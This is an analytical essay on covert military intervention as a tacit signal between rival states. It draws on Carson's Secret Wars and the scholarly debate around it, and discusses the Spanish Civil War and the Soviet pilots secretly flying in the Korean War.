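# Open Secrets and Tacit Signaling Through Covert Military Action

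## Covert actions that the enemy can see

A covert action is something a government does to change events in another country without admitting its role. The term covers forged documents, secret payments to political parties, coups, weapons for rebels, and soldiers sent without insignia to fight in a foreign war. When the action is military and the war is already under way, scholars call it covert intervention. Such operations were common in the Cold War, and cases have since been reported in places including Ukraine, Syria, Libya and Yemen.

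Covert military action often does not fool the enemy. Soviet pilots fought American pilots over Korea for two years, for instance, and American intelligence knew about it, but neither government told its own public. In *Secret Wars* (2018), Austin Carson uses this episode to ask why a state would intervene covertly if its adversary will find out, and why the adversary would then keep quiet. Carson calls the adversary's silence collusion, but "mutual silence" is more neutral because the two governments may never have agreed on anything.

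Covert military aid is likely to be detected. A state that sends aid abroad for months or years can hardly avoid leaving traces, and the major powers spend heavily on intelligence services that look for them. Carson grants that these services may miss many of the details, but they can often work out who the sponsor is. A sponsor that understands this and goes ahead anyway may want its rival to notice. The rival then learns that the sponsor cares enough about the war to take part in it. It also sees that the sponsor would rather not say so in public, and may conclude that the sponsor wants to keep the war small. A message that a state conveys through its actions, without a stated threat or promise, is called a tacit signal. The idea that covert action could carry such a signal is fairly new. Carson and Yarhi-Milo note in *Covert Communication* (2017) that most earlier research treated secrecy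 as uninformative, as something states choose instead of signaling.

### Seeing an action and admitting it

Specialists distinguish between "covert" and "clandestine", which everyday English treats as synonyms. Pasquale and Johnson explain that a covert operation conceals the actor, while a clandestine one conceals the operation itself. Burning down an arms depot is covert if nobody can prove who sent the arsonist. Recruiting a foreign official as a spy, one of the examples in the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2018), is clandestine because the recruitment is meant to go unnoticed. In Carson's usage, a state intervenes overtly when it sends troops and weapons without restricting what people can see and openly says they are its own. A covert intervener sends men out of uniform or weapons without military markings,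 or calls its soldiers "volunteers" or "advisers".

Who can see a covert action is a separate question from whether the state behind it admits it. Cormac and Aldrich (2018) argue in *Grey is the new black* that officials and scholars have confused the two, especially in the United States. By 1964, when Britain was running secret wars against Egyptian interests in Yemen and against Indonesia, a British government committee had distinguished "untraceable" operations, in which nobody could prove Britain's involvement, from "deniable" ones, in which there might be decent evidence of it but ministers still found it politically feasible to deny it in Parliament or at the United Nations. The denials about Yemen did not deceive President Nasser of Egypt, who sent the people running the operation a Christmas card.

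Crossing the two questions gives four combinations:

| | The sponsor admits it | The sponsor does not admit it |
|---|---|---|
| **The public can see it** | Overt action: the American ground war in South Vietnam | Open secret: American aid to the Afghan resistance in the 1980s |
| **The public cannot see it** | Secret at the time, admitted later: American intelligence contacts in North Africa and Thailand in the Second World War | Covert action in the strict sense: Soviet pilots in the Korean War |

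The same operation can be hidden at first and admitted later. According to Warner (2019), in *A Matter of Trust*, America's wartime intelligence agency, the Office of Strategic Services, kept its diplomacy in North Africa and Thailand secret while it lasted, then publicized it within months of the war's end. Operations can also become more open while they are still running. President Reagan began to hint in public that the United States was helping the Afghan fighters, and senators toured the border with Pakistan. Cormac and Aldrich therefore describe the operation as "barely unacknowledged".

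The rows of the table concern the public. In Korea and in Afghanistan alike, the rival government knew perfectly well what was going on.

### How much a definition lets in

The classic American definition of covert action dates from 1948, when the National Security Council approved operations for which US responsibility would not be evident to outsiders and which the government could "plausibly disclaim" if they came to light. The phrase "plausible deniability" comes from this wording. In December 1981, President Reagan's *Executive Order 12333* used the term "special activities" for operations abroad that officials plan and execute so that the American role is "not apparent or acknowledged publicly". The order excluded diplomacy and intelligence collection, so ordinary spying does not count. In 1991, Congress wrote a slightly different test into law, which requires only that the government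 not *intend* its role to be apparent or acknowledged.

The difference between the 1981 and 1991 wordings matters when an operation leaks. Before the CIA's failed landing of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, American newspapers had reported on the exiles' training camps in Florida and Guatemala. Read strictly, the 1981 wording would not cover the operation, because the American role was apparent, but the 1991 wording would, because the planners had hoped to hide that role.

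*Denying the Obvious* (Bloch and McManus 2024) compares the 1981 wording with two academic definitions. Carson and Yarhi-Milo count an action as covert if its sponsor does not acknowledge it and "most observing audiences do not know about or cannot attribute" it. (Attribution is the judgment of who did it.) Lindsey O'Rourke requires only that the intervening state not acknowledge its role publicly. The Soviet pilots in Korea meet all three definitions. The American drone campaign in Pakistan, which the press covered for years while Washington refused to acknowledge it, meets only O'Rourke's. The same is true of the Russian soldiers without insignia whom Moscow disowned in Ukraine in 2014. Bloch and McManus call such actions "nominally covert", Cormac and Aldrich call them "implausibly deniable", and Carson calls them "open secrets".

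Carson and Yarhi-Milo's case studies, Angola and Afghanistan, fit their own definition a little awkwardly. Cormac and Aldrich list both among the operations that hardly anyone could have missed, so the word "most" in the definition probably has to be read loosely in practice.

The definition of covert action also affects any count of it. O'Rourke (2017), in *Article Review 76*, reports that the United States tried to change foreign governments covertly 66 times during the Cold War and overtly 6 times. A later tally, cited by the Modern War Institute at West Point, lists 64 covert and 6 overt attempts between 1947 and 1989, and fewer than 40 percent of the covert ones put a new regime in power. By either count, most attempts were covert. But Preble, writing about the book in which O'Rourke published her data, quotes her finding that "most operations failed to remain covert". A stricter definition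 would presumably exclude some of the 64, though it is hard to guess how many without knowing who found out and when. The counts also cover regime change in general, including assassinations, coups and secret aid to dissidents, and only some of those operations were interventions in a war. They are evidence that states like to act without admitting it, but they show very little about how often states meant to send a message.

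### Knowing, and having to act on it

A covert intervention has at least four audiences, and it may be secret from only some of them. The rival government watches through its intelligence service. The local ally, meaning the side in the war that receives the help, sees the aid arrive. The publics of the intervening state and its rival may include hawks who want retaliation and doves who want out. Third parties, such as neutral governments, have no direct part in the exchange, but their good opinion may matter. An action can at the same time be plain to the rival and the local ally, a rumor to third parties, and unknown to voters.

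Everyone can know about an act without being sure that the others know. Bloch and McManus give the example of a professor who forbids outside reading in class. If a student glances at a phone and the professor carries on, the professor's authority is unharmed, because it is quite possible that the professor did not see. But if a student holds up a newspaper, the whole class can tell that the professor must have noticed, and doing nothing looks like giving in.

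Everyone can know a fact without it being common knowledge, which also requires that each person knows the others know it, knows that they know that, and so on. A government that has privately detected an intervention can do nothing without losing face. Once the sponsor announces the intervention, the government has to respond publicly or be seen declining to. The economist Thomas Schelling made the same point about the game of chicken, arguing that someone who is publicly invited to play and declines has already played and lost.

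Open secrets are harder to explain this way, because the sponsor still will not admit a fact that is more or less common knowledge. In *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars*, a set of reviews of Carson's book introduced by Goddard (2020), Dan Reiter asks why the "fig leaf" of denial should matter when everybody can see past it. He thinks the answer lies in the general psychology of how people ignore obvious but awkward facts, and that nobody has worked it out properly. Bloch and McManus offer a partial answer, that an act is a challenge only if its author intends it as one. A state that denies an attack has at least declined to make it a challenge. That seems plausible, but it is a claim about how people react and needs testing on people.

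### Schelling's bargaining and Goffman's stage

In an interview with E-International Relations (*Austin Carson*, 2019), Carson credits Schelling and the sociologist Erving Goffman with showing him that one could study how states manage appearances.

Schelling contributed the idea of tacit bargaining. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he asked how people reach an understanding when they cannot talk or cannot trust what they hear. He asked a group of people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if they had not agreed on a place or time and could not communicate. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. They coordinated by looking for the answer that stood out and that the other person would also expect to stand out.

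Schelling thought that enemies limit wars by watching what each other does and refrains from doing, and by settling on lines simple enough to recognize without discussion, such as a river or a ban on a whole class of weapon. Two armies can arrive at "no gas" without negotiating, but they would need a treaty to agree on "some gas". Acknowledgment might supply another such line, because a government has either admitted that its forces are fighting or it has not. In Carson's account, the great powers are trying to avoid, among other things, direct, large-scale combat between them that is "publicly acknowledged".

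The theater metaphor comes from Goffman's *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* (1959), which describes social life as a series of performances. Each has a front stage, which the audience can see, and a backstage, where the performers stop acting. In one of his examples, the staff of a hotel in the Shetland Islands behaved one way in the dining room and quite another in the kitchen. He noticed that audiences often help maintain the performance. A guest who overhears a quarrel in the kitchen, for example, will generally pretend not to have heard it.

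Carson compares a limited war to a theater performance. The front stage is whatever everyone can see, and covert activity happens backstage. The audience that worries him most is the domestic hawks. Unusually, he describes the adversary as a "co-star" rather than part of the audience. The adversary has access to the backstage and sees most of what happens there, while ordinary citizens usually see none of it.

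In the metaphor, the performers have to share conventions, for example that "volunteers" count as covert and regular soldiers do not. Goddard points out in her introduction that Carson doesn't explain where these conventions come from.

### Older explanations of secrecy

Scholars had explanations for covert action long before anyone thought of it as a signal, the most obvious being surprise. Carson gives the example of China, which hid its entry into the Korean War in 1950 to catch the American-led forces off guard. Surprise explains much military secrecy, but not secrecy toward an enemy who already knows about the operation. A state might still have reason to hide the size of its force or its supply routes from such an enemy, but that does not explain why it would deny being there.

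Warner argues that an operation must stay deniable for a crucial period, and that once it is exposed, its sponsors typically get both "failure and notoriety". Cormac and Aldrich disagree, and the history seems to favor them on this point. Aid to the Afghan resistance was visible for years, and they count it among the operations that exposure did not ruin.

Another explanation is that leaders hide interventions from their own voters. A leader who wants to fight when the public does not can fight in secret, and the usual example is the American entry into Vietnam. This could explain secrecy even when the enemy knows about the intervention, because the leader is hiding it from people at home. But if the intervener is vulnerable to opposition from dovish voters, a rival with proof of the intervention ought to publish it. The explanation also doesn't account for a government that keeps denying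 what its own country's newspapers have printed. It perhaps holds in part if the leader's motive is narrower. Richard Helms, a former head of the CIA, said that covert action was meant to keep such things from blowing up "in the President's face", and a president may escape formal responsibility even for an operation that everyone has read about.

O'Rourke's own cases suggest a simpler motive, which is cost. She writes that American policymakers understood that an invasion was more likely to succeed in Guatemala in 1954 and in Chile between 1964 and 1973, but chose covert means because the stakes did not justify the expense. Cost explains why an operation was small, but it does not really explain why its sponsor kept silent about it after the other side had noticed.

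The legal explanation developed by the political scientist Michael Poznansky best accounts for covert action that the enemy knows about. Since 1945, international law has forbidden states to intervene in one another's affairs except on a few recognized grounds. Poznansky argues that a leader who has no such ground acts covertly to appear to comply. The intended audience is mainly other governments. Warner adds that a state can build coalitions more easily if others see it as law-abiding. On this account, even an implausible denial may help, because a government that denies breaking a rule is at least not claiming the right to break it. The Hudson Institute's review of Carson's book, *Secret Wars*, suggests a related motive: a state whose propaganda presents it as peaceful cannot comfortably admit to an intervention.

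But law and propaganda explain only the intervener's silence. If the intervener has broken the rules, its rival would seem to gain by saying so, yet in Korea the rival said nothing. The Hudson Institute review suggests two reasons. A government that complains loudly and then does little shows its weakness, and news of a wider conflict might frighten its own public into opposing the war. Carson argues that both governments fear a much larger war that neither could control once their publics knew about the intervention.

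## How secrecy can keep a war limited

In Carson's theory, leaders fear a war that spreads across a region or beyond it, or one in which major powers openly fight each other on a large scale. In *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015), an article about Korea, Carson presented secrecy as a way to set lasting limits on a war. His book extends the argument to other wars and follows it through a series of decisions.

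### From intervention to escalation

The series starts when a major power wants to help one side in a local war. It can send people and weapons openly or covertly. Carson expects it to act covertly when the risk of escalation is severe, for example when its forces may fight those of another major power or when its help would spread the fighting to a new country.

A rival power then detects the intervention, as major powers "almost always" do, according to the publisher's summary of Carson. The rival can expose it, by publishing evidence or confirming somebody else's allegation, or it can keep quiet. Carson points out that to keep quiet, the rival must both hold back its own evidence and deny or ignore any press reports. If the press uncovers the operation anyway, the sponsor still has to decide whether to admit it. The war may grow or stay small after any of these decisions, but Carson thinks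 it is more likely to stay small if both governments say nothing.

He dates the practice to the First World War. He told E-International Relations that leaders had watched a regional war grow into a general one and understood that miscalculation and hawkish pressure at home had contributed. The means of fighting in secret also improved around then. Winter-Levy (2019) notes in *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret*, a review of the book, that aircraft and submarines made it easier for a state to use force anonymously.

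### Hawks and misreadings

Suppose one government announces that its pilots have been shooting down another's planes. The second government's leader might prefer not to retaliate, but legislators, newspapers and generals will want revenge. If the leader does retaliate, the first leader comes under the same pressure, and reprisals that neither leader wanted can turn a small war into a large one. If the public doesn't know about the fighting, both leaders can accept their losses without responding. An intervener that hides its role therefore protects both its own leader and its rival's from hawks. Carson thinks dictators face this pressure too, from elites if not from voters.

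This picture of the public is the reverse of the usual one, in which leaders hide wars from voters who want peace. John Schuessler, who has written about leaders of that kind, asks in Goddard's roundtable how the same public can be both too dovish and too hawkish. Carson replies that it depends on timing. Before a war, a leader may have to bring a reluctant public along, but once fighting has started, and before the two sides have settled into limits, looking restrained can be politically dangerous. That seems reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test. Leaders could have reason to hide a war from either kind of public, so the evidence has to come from what they said in private about their reasons.

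The other danger is that the rival misreads the intervener's aims. Governments tend to assume the worst about each other, and a rival that sees foreign soldiers arrive in a war zone cannot tell how far the intervener means to go. Covert intervention reduces this danger because it tacitly signals what Carson, quoted by Winter-Levy, calls a "blend of moderate resolve and moderate restraint".

The rival has reason to believe in the restraint because acting covertly puts the intervener at a disadvantage, Abram Shulsky argues in his review of Carson in the *Naval War College Review*. The intervener may have to send a smaller force with less conspicuous weapons, and supply it in roundabout ways. It also gives up the credit for standing by an ally. A government that wanted victory above everything else would be unlikely to accept these disadvantages. The rival can show restraint in return by passing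 up the easy propaganda victory of exposing the intervention. Carson told E-International Relations that a rival that goes public instead suggests that it doesn't care much about the limits the intervener has crossed.

States hide troops when preparing a surprise attack as well as when trying to keep a war limited. Shulsky mentions that a small covert intervention may be meant to put the enemy off guard before a larger one. A rival that finds hidden soldiers therefore has to look for other clues about their purpose. Presumably a force that stays about the same size for a year is more reassuring than one that doubles every month.

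Secrecy protects leaders from hawks only until the hawks learn what is happening. It can also send a message to the rival government, provided the rival knows about the operation, and that message may still work after the public finds out. Carson explains open secrets this way. By refusing to acknowledge an operation that has been widely reported, the sponsor shows the rival that it still wants a limited war.

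### What silence is worth

The detecting government's choice is easier to see with numbers. The ones below are invented for illustration, and the units are arbitrary.

Suppose that exposing the intervention would bring the government a propaganda gain of 5 but raise the chance of a large war by 2 percentage points. If a large war would be a loss of 1,000 on the same scale, the added risk is an expected loss of 0.02 × 1,000 = 20. This is larger than the gain of 5, so the government does better by keeping quiet.

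A large war would do so much harm that, with these numbers, silence is the better choice whenever exposure would raise the chance of war by more than half a percentage point. No intelligence service can estimate the risk of war that precisely, so in practice the choice probably depends on how nervous officials are.

Now suppose that somebody else, such as a newspaper or a third government, will expose the intervention with probability 0.8. The detecting government's silence prevents the added risk only in the remaining 20 percent of cases, so it saves 0.2 × 20 = 4. This is less than the propaganda gain of 5, and the government does better to expose the operation itself. In general, if *G* is the gain from exposure, *p* the added chance of war, *L* the cost of that war and *q* the probability that others will talk, silence is better when

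(1 − *q*) × *p* × *L* > *G*.

With the numbers above, the balance tips when *q* reaches 0.75.

This calculation treats publicity as equally dangerous whether it comes from a government or the press. Carson would disagree, because he thinks official silence still does some good after the press has reported the story. If silence averted even a quarter of the added risk in those cases, it would save another 0.8 × 0.25 × 20 = 4. That would bring the total saving to 8 and make silence the better choice again.

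| Illustrative case | Gain from exposure | Saving from silence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else will expose the intervention | 5 | 20 | Silence |
| Others will expose it with probability 0.8 | 5 | 4 | Exposure |
| The same, but official silence still averts a quarter of the risk after a leak | 5 | 8 | Silence |

The last two rows have become more relevant since the Cold War. Winter-Levy lists commercial satellite images, smartphones, social media and private investigators such as the research group Bellingcat among the reasons covert programs now come to light more often. Carson answers that states may come to rely more on open secrets. Whether they can depends on how much less provocative an unconfirmed report is than a confirmed one.

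In Goddard's roundtable, Jessica Weeks raises a deeper problem. Carson expects a government to keep quiet when others do, but he doesn't explain why the others keep quiet. In the example, *q* may itself result from other governments' guesses. If two governments with the same payoffs have both detected the intervention, they will both stay silent if each expects the other to, but hurry to talk first if each expects the other to talk. We can't predict which will happen from the payoffs alone, and Carson doesn't address this point in his reply to the reviewers.

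### Germany, Italy and the Soviet Union in Spain

The Spanish Civil War began in 1936, when part of the army rebelled against the Republic's government. France proposed an agreement that European states would arm neither side, and Britain supported it at once. Every European state except Switzerland signed it. According to *International Context*, a historical overview of the war, the agreement was a charade from the start. Germany, Italy and Portugal kept helping the rebels, and the Soviet Union began helping the Republic a few weeks later.

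Carson treats the German, Italian and Soviet roles as covert interventions. Winter-Levy reports that Carson found archival records of German officials tracking the secret Soviet role and adjusting Germany's own to avoid strengthening hawkish opinion in France and Britain. The Germans were worried about what voters abroad might demand of their governments, as one would expect from Carson's account of hawks. Carson also counts Germany among the governments that detected a covert intervention and kept quiet about it. This care is striking because Hitler was not generally cautious.

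Other explanations fit Spain as well. Germany, Italy and the Soviet Union had all promised to stay out, so a legal motive like the one Poznansky describes would also explain why they acted covertly. Britain and France had their own reason to tolerate the pretense. *International Context* describes non-intervention as part of the policy of appeasement, which aimed to avoid a new war with Germany. That policy was meant to avoid escalation, but it looks more like giving way to a rival than like two rivals agreeing on limits. The fighting did stay in Spain, but Germany invaded Poland five months after it ended.

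### Sixteen interventions

Carson tests the theory on four wars: Spain, Korea, Vietnam from 1964 to 1968, and Afghanistan from 1979 to 1986. Several outside powers intervened in each, so he can compare decisions within the same conflict.

Carson chose wars that had some major-power involvement and could have become much larger. He told E-International Relations that the theory covers sustained covert campaigns in such wars. It leaves out peacetime covert action and isolated raids, such as American special operations in Pakistan, where other motives for secrecy matter more. Small Wars Journal (2020) likewise observes that he doesn't claim to explain every limited war or every covert intervention.

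For each intervention, Carson checks whether the government did what the theory predicts, given the risk of escalation, and whether the records suggest that it acted for the reasons the theory gives. Schuessler, writing in Goddard's roundtable, counts 12 of the 16 interventions as fitting the theory on both points. He adds that Carson is frank about the cases where the evidence is mixed or weak.

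Twelve out of sixteen is a good result for a theory about motives, especially since Carson checked the reasoning as well as the behavior. But it doesn't measure whether secrecy kept these wars small. All four stayed short of the general war that leaders feared, so testing the effect of secrecy would also require looking at wars that grew despite it and wars that stayed small without it.

The evidence is also uneven. Dan Reiter warns in the same roundtable that it tends to be thinner for recent interventions, small ones and those by authoritarian governments. Half a century after the Vietnam War, historians still have no reliable figure for how many Soviet troops took part or how many died. Carson agrees that scholars should admit more uncertainty and thinks the problem extends well beyond his own cases. If his findings are right, the standard datasets political scientists use are wrong about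 who fought in some wars.

### Wars that a state can afford to lose

Schuessler's main objection is that the theory needs a large war to be both so ruinous that every major power wants to avoid it and so easy to stumble into that they go to great lengths to prevent it. Schuessler finds this combination odd. If everyone agreed that escalation would be a disaster, hawks should have less influence, and rivals should find it easier to tell each other that they want limits.

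Schuessler suspects that low stakes, rather than secrecy, kept the wars Carson studied limited. The powers involved cared enough to intervene but could accept defeat. When defeat would be worse than escalation, a government has no reason to hold back. He concludes that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would not follow Carson's pattern.

Carson replies in Goddard's roundtable by distinguishing escalation that leaders intend from escalation that they slide into. Two governments that dread a large war can still end up in one, because each retaliates for the last blow and neither controls where the process ends. This answers the first half of the objection well, but it doesn't address the stakes, and Carson never mentions Taiwan in the reply. Schuessler seems to be right on this point. Reiter's comments support him, since Reiter cites Spain as a war in which the interveners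 could accept a limited role because they did not care very strongly who won.

Reiter objects that some missions are too big to hide. In October 1950, United Nations forces had overrun North Korea and American troops were threatening the Chinese border. China wanted to drive them off the peninsula, and a force small enough to conceal could not have done it. The American ground war in South Vietnam was also too big to hide. By contrast, the Soviet Union could keep its role in Vietnam small and covert because North Vietnam was not losing.

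Carson accepts that this objection is "almost certainly true". He adds that a government can still deny a large intervention, for instance by calling its soldiers volunteers. Even so, if covert interventions are usually small, they may be less likely to spread a war simply because of their size. A fair comparison would be between covert and overt interventions of about the same size.

### Leaders who look passive

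Carson assumes that leaders want to avoid a large war for their country's sake, while the public leans toward retaliation. Weeks doubts that leaders are so public-spirited. If the public does want retaliation, a democratic leader who intervenes covertly would appear to be doing nothing about a threat that voters want confronted. Opponents would call the leader weak, and few politicians would tolerate that for long. If the operation leaked, voters who felt deceived would also be angry.

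Carson's cases suggest that Weeks has a point. The democracies that intervened covertly usually also had an overt role in the same war. Weeks finds only one substantial exception, the American intervention in Afghanistan that started in 1980, when the American public was tired of war and unlikely to push its leaders into one.

In his reply in Goddard's roundtable, Carson concedes that covert action can give a false impression of inaction and that his book says little about this problem. He suggests that it may be why leaders combine overt and covert operations, using the visible one to satisfy the public and the hidden one for the riskier work. A president could also brief hawkish legislators privately. And when the press reports a covert operation, as it did with Afghanistan, the coverage may reassure hawks at home that the government is acting. This last suggestion is a little awkward for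 the theory, because the rival's hawks can see the coverage too. Carson grants that wide coverage makes secrecy less effective at controlling escalation, but he thinks some of the benefit remains.

Carson guesses that a regional or nuclear war would usually also be bad for leaders who care mostly about staying in office. They may make military threats to please the public, but they still have reason to stop well short of a large war.

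Weeks also argues that leaders help create the risks they then use secrecy to manage. If a government acts covertly because it fears escalation, its decision to take such a dangerous step still needs explaining, and its regime type may be the reason. Autocrats face less punishment at home for risky wars and can keep secrets more easily. If so, covert action and a high risk of escalation would tend to occur together even if neither caused the other.

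Carson has two answers. First, a leader doesn't set the risk alone, because the opponent and outside powers also affect how a war develops. Second, his cases include covert interventions under Hitler, Brezhnev and Truman, who had very little in common as rulers. This variety shows that secrecy isn't peculiar to one kind of regime, but sixteen interventions are too few to settle whether all regimes are equally likely to use it.

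### Collusion in favor of a fight

In Carson's account, rivals cooperate to avoid a larger war, but they can also cooperate to have one. *Collusion Among Adversaries* (Malis 2025) presents a formal model of a leader who wants a third party, such as voters, a legislature or an allied state, to support a fight. The third party will support it only if it thinks war is coming anyway, so the leader needs the enemy to look threatening.

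The leader first sends the enemy a private message, which may be provocative or reassuring. Sending it does not in itself make the leader worse off. The enemy then decides whether to mobilize. The third party sees whether the enemy mobilizes and decides whether to support the leader. Finally, the leader and the enemy each choose whether to attack.

Malis argues that an enemy may let itself be provoked because it can't tell whether the threat is a bluff, even though mobilizing gives the leader the support that the leader wants. In another invented example, if the enemy mobilizes, the third party backs the leader and the enemy loses 3 in the war that follows. If it doesn't mobilize, it loses 10 when the threat is real, because it is attacked without fighting back, and nothing when the threat is a bluff. The enemy does better to mobilize if it puts the chance of a real attack above 30 percent.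 Mobilizing then gives the enemy's leader a better-prepared army and the other leader a willing public.

Malis gives the Franco-Prussian War of 1870 as an example. Bismarck wanted a French attack to unite the smaller German states behind Prussia, and the Ems Dispatch, a provocative message to the French, helped bring one on. The method can fail. According to Malis, South Korea's government tried to provoke the North in 2024, partly by flying drones that dropped propaganda leaflets. Kim Jong Un did not mobilize, and the South Korean public overwhelmingly rejected President Yoon's attempt to impose martial law.

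The rivals in this model create a public confrontation, while Carson's conceal fighting that is already going on. Both kinds of cooperation work by managing what a third party sees, so enemies who cooperate in secret are not necessarily keeping the peace. The model does not imply that private contact between enemies is dangerous on the whole, because a leader can use messages to reassure an enemy as well as to provoke one, and some enemies who would otherwise have mobilized out of fear will then stand down. Malis finds that private messages make peace more likely when every level of hostility in the range is equally likely.

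## Soviet pilots in the Korean War

Carson's *Facing Off and Saving Face* (*International Organization*, 2016) compares several outside interventions in the Korean War. Much of its evidence comes from the air war between Soviet and American pilots.

North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950, and the United States led a United Nations force to repel the attack. By October that force had broken the North Korean army and was advancing toward the Yalu River, the border between Korea and Manchuria, in northeastern China. China was preparing to send an army across the Yalu but had hardly any air force to protect the bridges.

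Stalin had promised Mao Zedong that the Soviet Union would handle the air war. According to Steven Zaloga's *The Russians in MiG Alley* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1991), he had changed his mind by 10 October because he feared American bombers and did not want to give Washington a pretext for a nuclear attack. He also ordered Soviet advisers out of North Korean divisions in case the enemy captured one. He eventually offered China more MiG-15 jet fighters and some direct air support, which meant that Soviet pilots would fight Americans.

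### Arrival and disguise

On 1 November 1950, swept-wing jets surprised UN pilots over the Yalu. In a history of the air war reviewed in The Washington Times (2003), Xiaoming Zhang identifies the attackers as Russians. As late as 1983, the US Air Force's official history suggested they were Chinese.

The Soviet pilots flew from Chinese airfields in Manchuria. According to Zaloga, their planes had North Korean markings and they wore North Korean uniforms, but the historian Kathryn Weathersby, interviewed for American RadioWorks' *Avoiding World War III*, describes both as Chinese. The pilots had orders to speak Korean on the radio. Few if any knew the language, so they carried lists of common messages spelled out in Cyrillic letters. They could not keep this up in a dogfight, and commanders gradually relaxed the rules. Later in the war, Soviet MiGs often flew with Soviet insignia.

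The limits on where the pilots could fly lasted longer. They had to avoid the Yellow Sea and UN-held territory. Lineer (1993), in *Evolution of Cold War Rules of Engagement*, places their southern limit at a line between Pyongyang and Wonsan, well inside North Korea, and notes that it put them at a tactical disadvantage. After attacking American bombers in May 1951, Lieutenant Yevgeny Stelmakh parachuted into UN-held territory and shot himself to avoid capture.

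American intelligence could identify Soviet pilots by hearing them speak Russian on the radio, but a captured pilot could have proved Soviet involvement to the world. Moscow became careless about the radio while still guarding against capture, which suggests that it cared more about public proof than about what Washington knew.

Zaloga thinks Stalin probably expected to keep his airmen's presence secret. If so, Stalin didn't intend the operation as a tacit signal when it began, even though American officials learned about Soviet resolve and restraint from it.

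### How large the air war was

The first large Soviet unit was a fighter division under Colonel Ivan Kozhedub, the leading Soviet ace of the Second World War. Stalin forbade him to fly in combat. In the spring of 1951, the 64th Corps took charge of the growing number of fighter divisions and of radar and antiaircraft crews, a role Soviet troops would repeat in North Vietnam.

The corps had 26,000 men by mid-1951, according to Lineer. Winter-Levy writes that the CIA reported that as many as 30,000 Russians were "physically involved" in the war and that they flew more than 150 aircraft in daily missions. According to Soviet accounts that Zaloga cites, about 70,000 air-defense troops served along the Yalu. The 70,000 figure covers the whole war, during which Moscow rotated at least twelve air divisions through the area, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with the others.

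These units changed how the Americans fought. On 12 April 1951, Kozhedub's regiments attacked B-29 bombers raiding a bridge at Sinuiju and shot down three, the heaviest American loss in a raid until then. By the following winter, the US Air Force considered daylight B-29 missions too dangerous and switched to bombing at night.

Soviet and American figures for American aircraft losses differ widely. Soviet accounts claim 1,200 planes shot down. The US Air Force acknowledges losing 139 in air combat, 121 fighters and 18 bombers. Air & Space Forces Magazine calls the Soviet claims "grossly exaggerated" because commanders tended to accept them without checking. Diego Zampini, a researcher cited on the website Weapons and Warfare, thinks at least half of about 1,300 Soviet claims are unsubstantiated. That would leave at most about 650, which is still more than four times the American figure. Some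 of the gap may exist because the American figure covers only Air Force losses in air combat.

American F-86 Sabre pilots claimed to have shot down 792 MiGs, a total that includes planes flown by Chinese and North Koreans. In its final report, available from the Wilson Center as *Report from the 64th Fighter Aviation Corps of the Soviet Air Forces* (1953), the Soviet corps explained why its fighters had become less effective.

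### Listening to the controllers

American intelligence identified the pilots largely by listening to their radios. In *The Korean War*, a short history for the National Security Agency, Hatch and Benson (2000) write that American listeners had found a Soviet air force communications network in China by early July 1950. After March 1951, intercepts showed that Soviet controllers were directing fighters over the northernmost part of Korea.

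The Americans could listen in on Soviet pilots fairly easily because Soviet doctrine had ground controllers direct them by radio. In American Heritage's *Attack The Sabres* (2025), a former Air Force linguist recalls that his small team in Seoul monitored the Soviet frequencies all day. The controllers changed their call signs at the end of each month, but by then the Americans knew their voices. He once heard a controller order planes circling over Manchuria to cross the river and attack, and the Russian flight leader refuse with an obscenity. Another operator, quoted in RallyPoint's *Korean War*, recalled that "we were fighting our own little war with the Soviets."

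The listeners passed warnings to American pilots within moments, disguised as radar information. In late April 1951, one such warning let American fighters escape a trap by Soviet planes. Hatch and Benson report that American pilots shot down many more MiGs per plane lost when this source was working than when it was not.

The disguise suggests a simple reason for American silence, unrelated to escalation. If Washington had published its best evidence, Moscow would have learned how closely the Americans were listening and could have changed its procedures. This doesn't fully explain the silence, because officials could have accused Moscow without saying how they knew. But Moscow would have denied the accusation, and making it without proof might have damaged American credibility, as Lineer points out.

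Knowledge of the air war spread slowly beyond the two governments:

| Period | Who knew | What the American public heard |
|---|---|---|
| November 1950 to early 1951 | Soviet and Chinese leaders; probably the US National Security Council | Officials let the pilots pass as Chinese |
| 1951 to July 1953 | Intercept operators, senior commanders and readers of top secret intelligence; many American pilots had suspicions | The same story |
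| Late 1953 | Returning American prisoners as well | Some prisoners' stories about Soviet involvement |
| Early 1980s | Some academics as well | An anonymous academic's account, alongside an official history that pointed to Chinese pilots |
| From 1989 | Anyone who read the Soviet press | Soviet veterans' own accounts |

In 1981, the academic told The Christian Science Monitor's *Inside Report (6)* that the Soviets already discussed their role openly in their military writings and were proud of it.

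### What Washington did with the knowledge

In July 1952, American analysts wrote in a top secret estimate, the State Department's *Communist Capabilities and Probable Courses of Action in Korea*, that Soviet participation appeared so extensive that "a de facto air war exists" between the UN and the Soviet Union. They judged that Moscow almost certainly believed it could send more air power "under methods presently employed" without serious risk of a larger war, but was unlikely to believe it could send its pilots over UN-held territory without grave risk of a global war.

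This is good evidence that American intelligence had received something like a tacit signal. The analysts concluded, without any Soviet promise, that Moscow was willing to fight but wanted to avoid a global war. The "methods" presumably included the disguises. But the analysts specified only a geographical boundary, so it is hard to tell how much the secrecy itself reassured them.

Analysts also seem to have become used to the fighting. In August 1951, the CIA suggested, in a passage Lineer reproduces, that if the communist armies faced defeat, Moscow might send "volunteer" forces, or even enough troops to create "a de facto local war" with the United States. A year later, analysts used almost the same words to describe combat that was already going on, and treated it as tolerable to both sides.

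Washington's reasons for keeping quiet are harder to document. Lineer thinks the National Security Council most likely knew about the Soviet pilots by late 1950 or early 1951, though he could not establish exactly when it had confirmation. He reasons that an announcement by Truman might have led the public to demand a declaration of war, that a leak could have had the same result if officials did nothing, and that active concealment offered the best chance of keeping the war small. This is sensible, but it is his reconstruction of what officials "might have" thought, not a record of their discussions. Weathersby, a specialist on the war, also says Truman kept the secret "precisely so that there would not be a domestic outcry" for war with the Soviet Union, but she doesn't cite a document for this in the interview.

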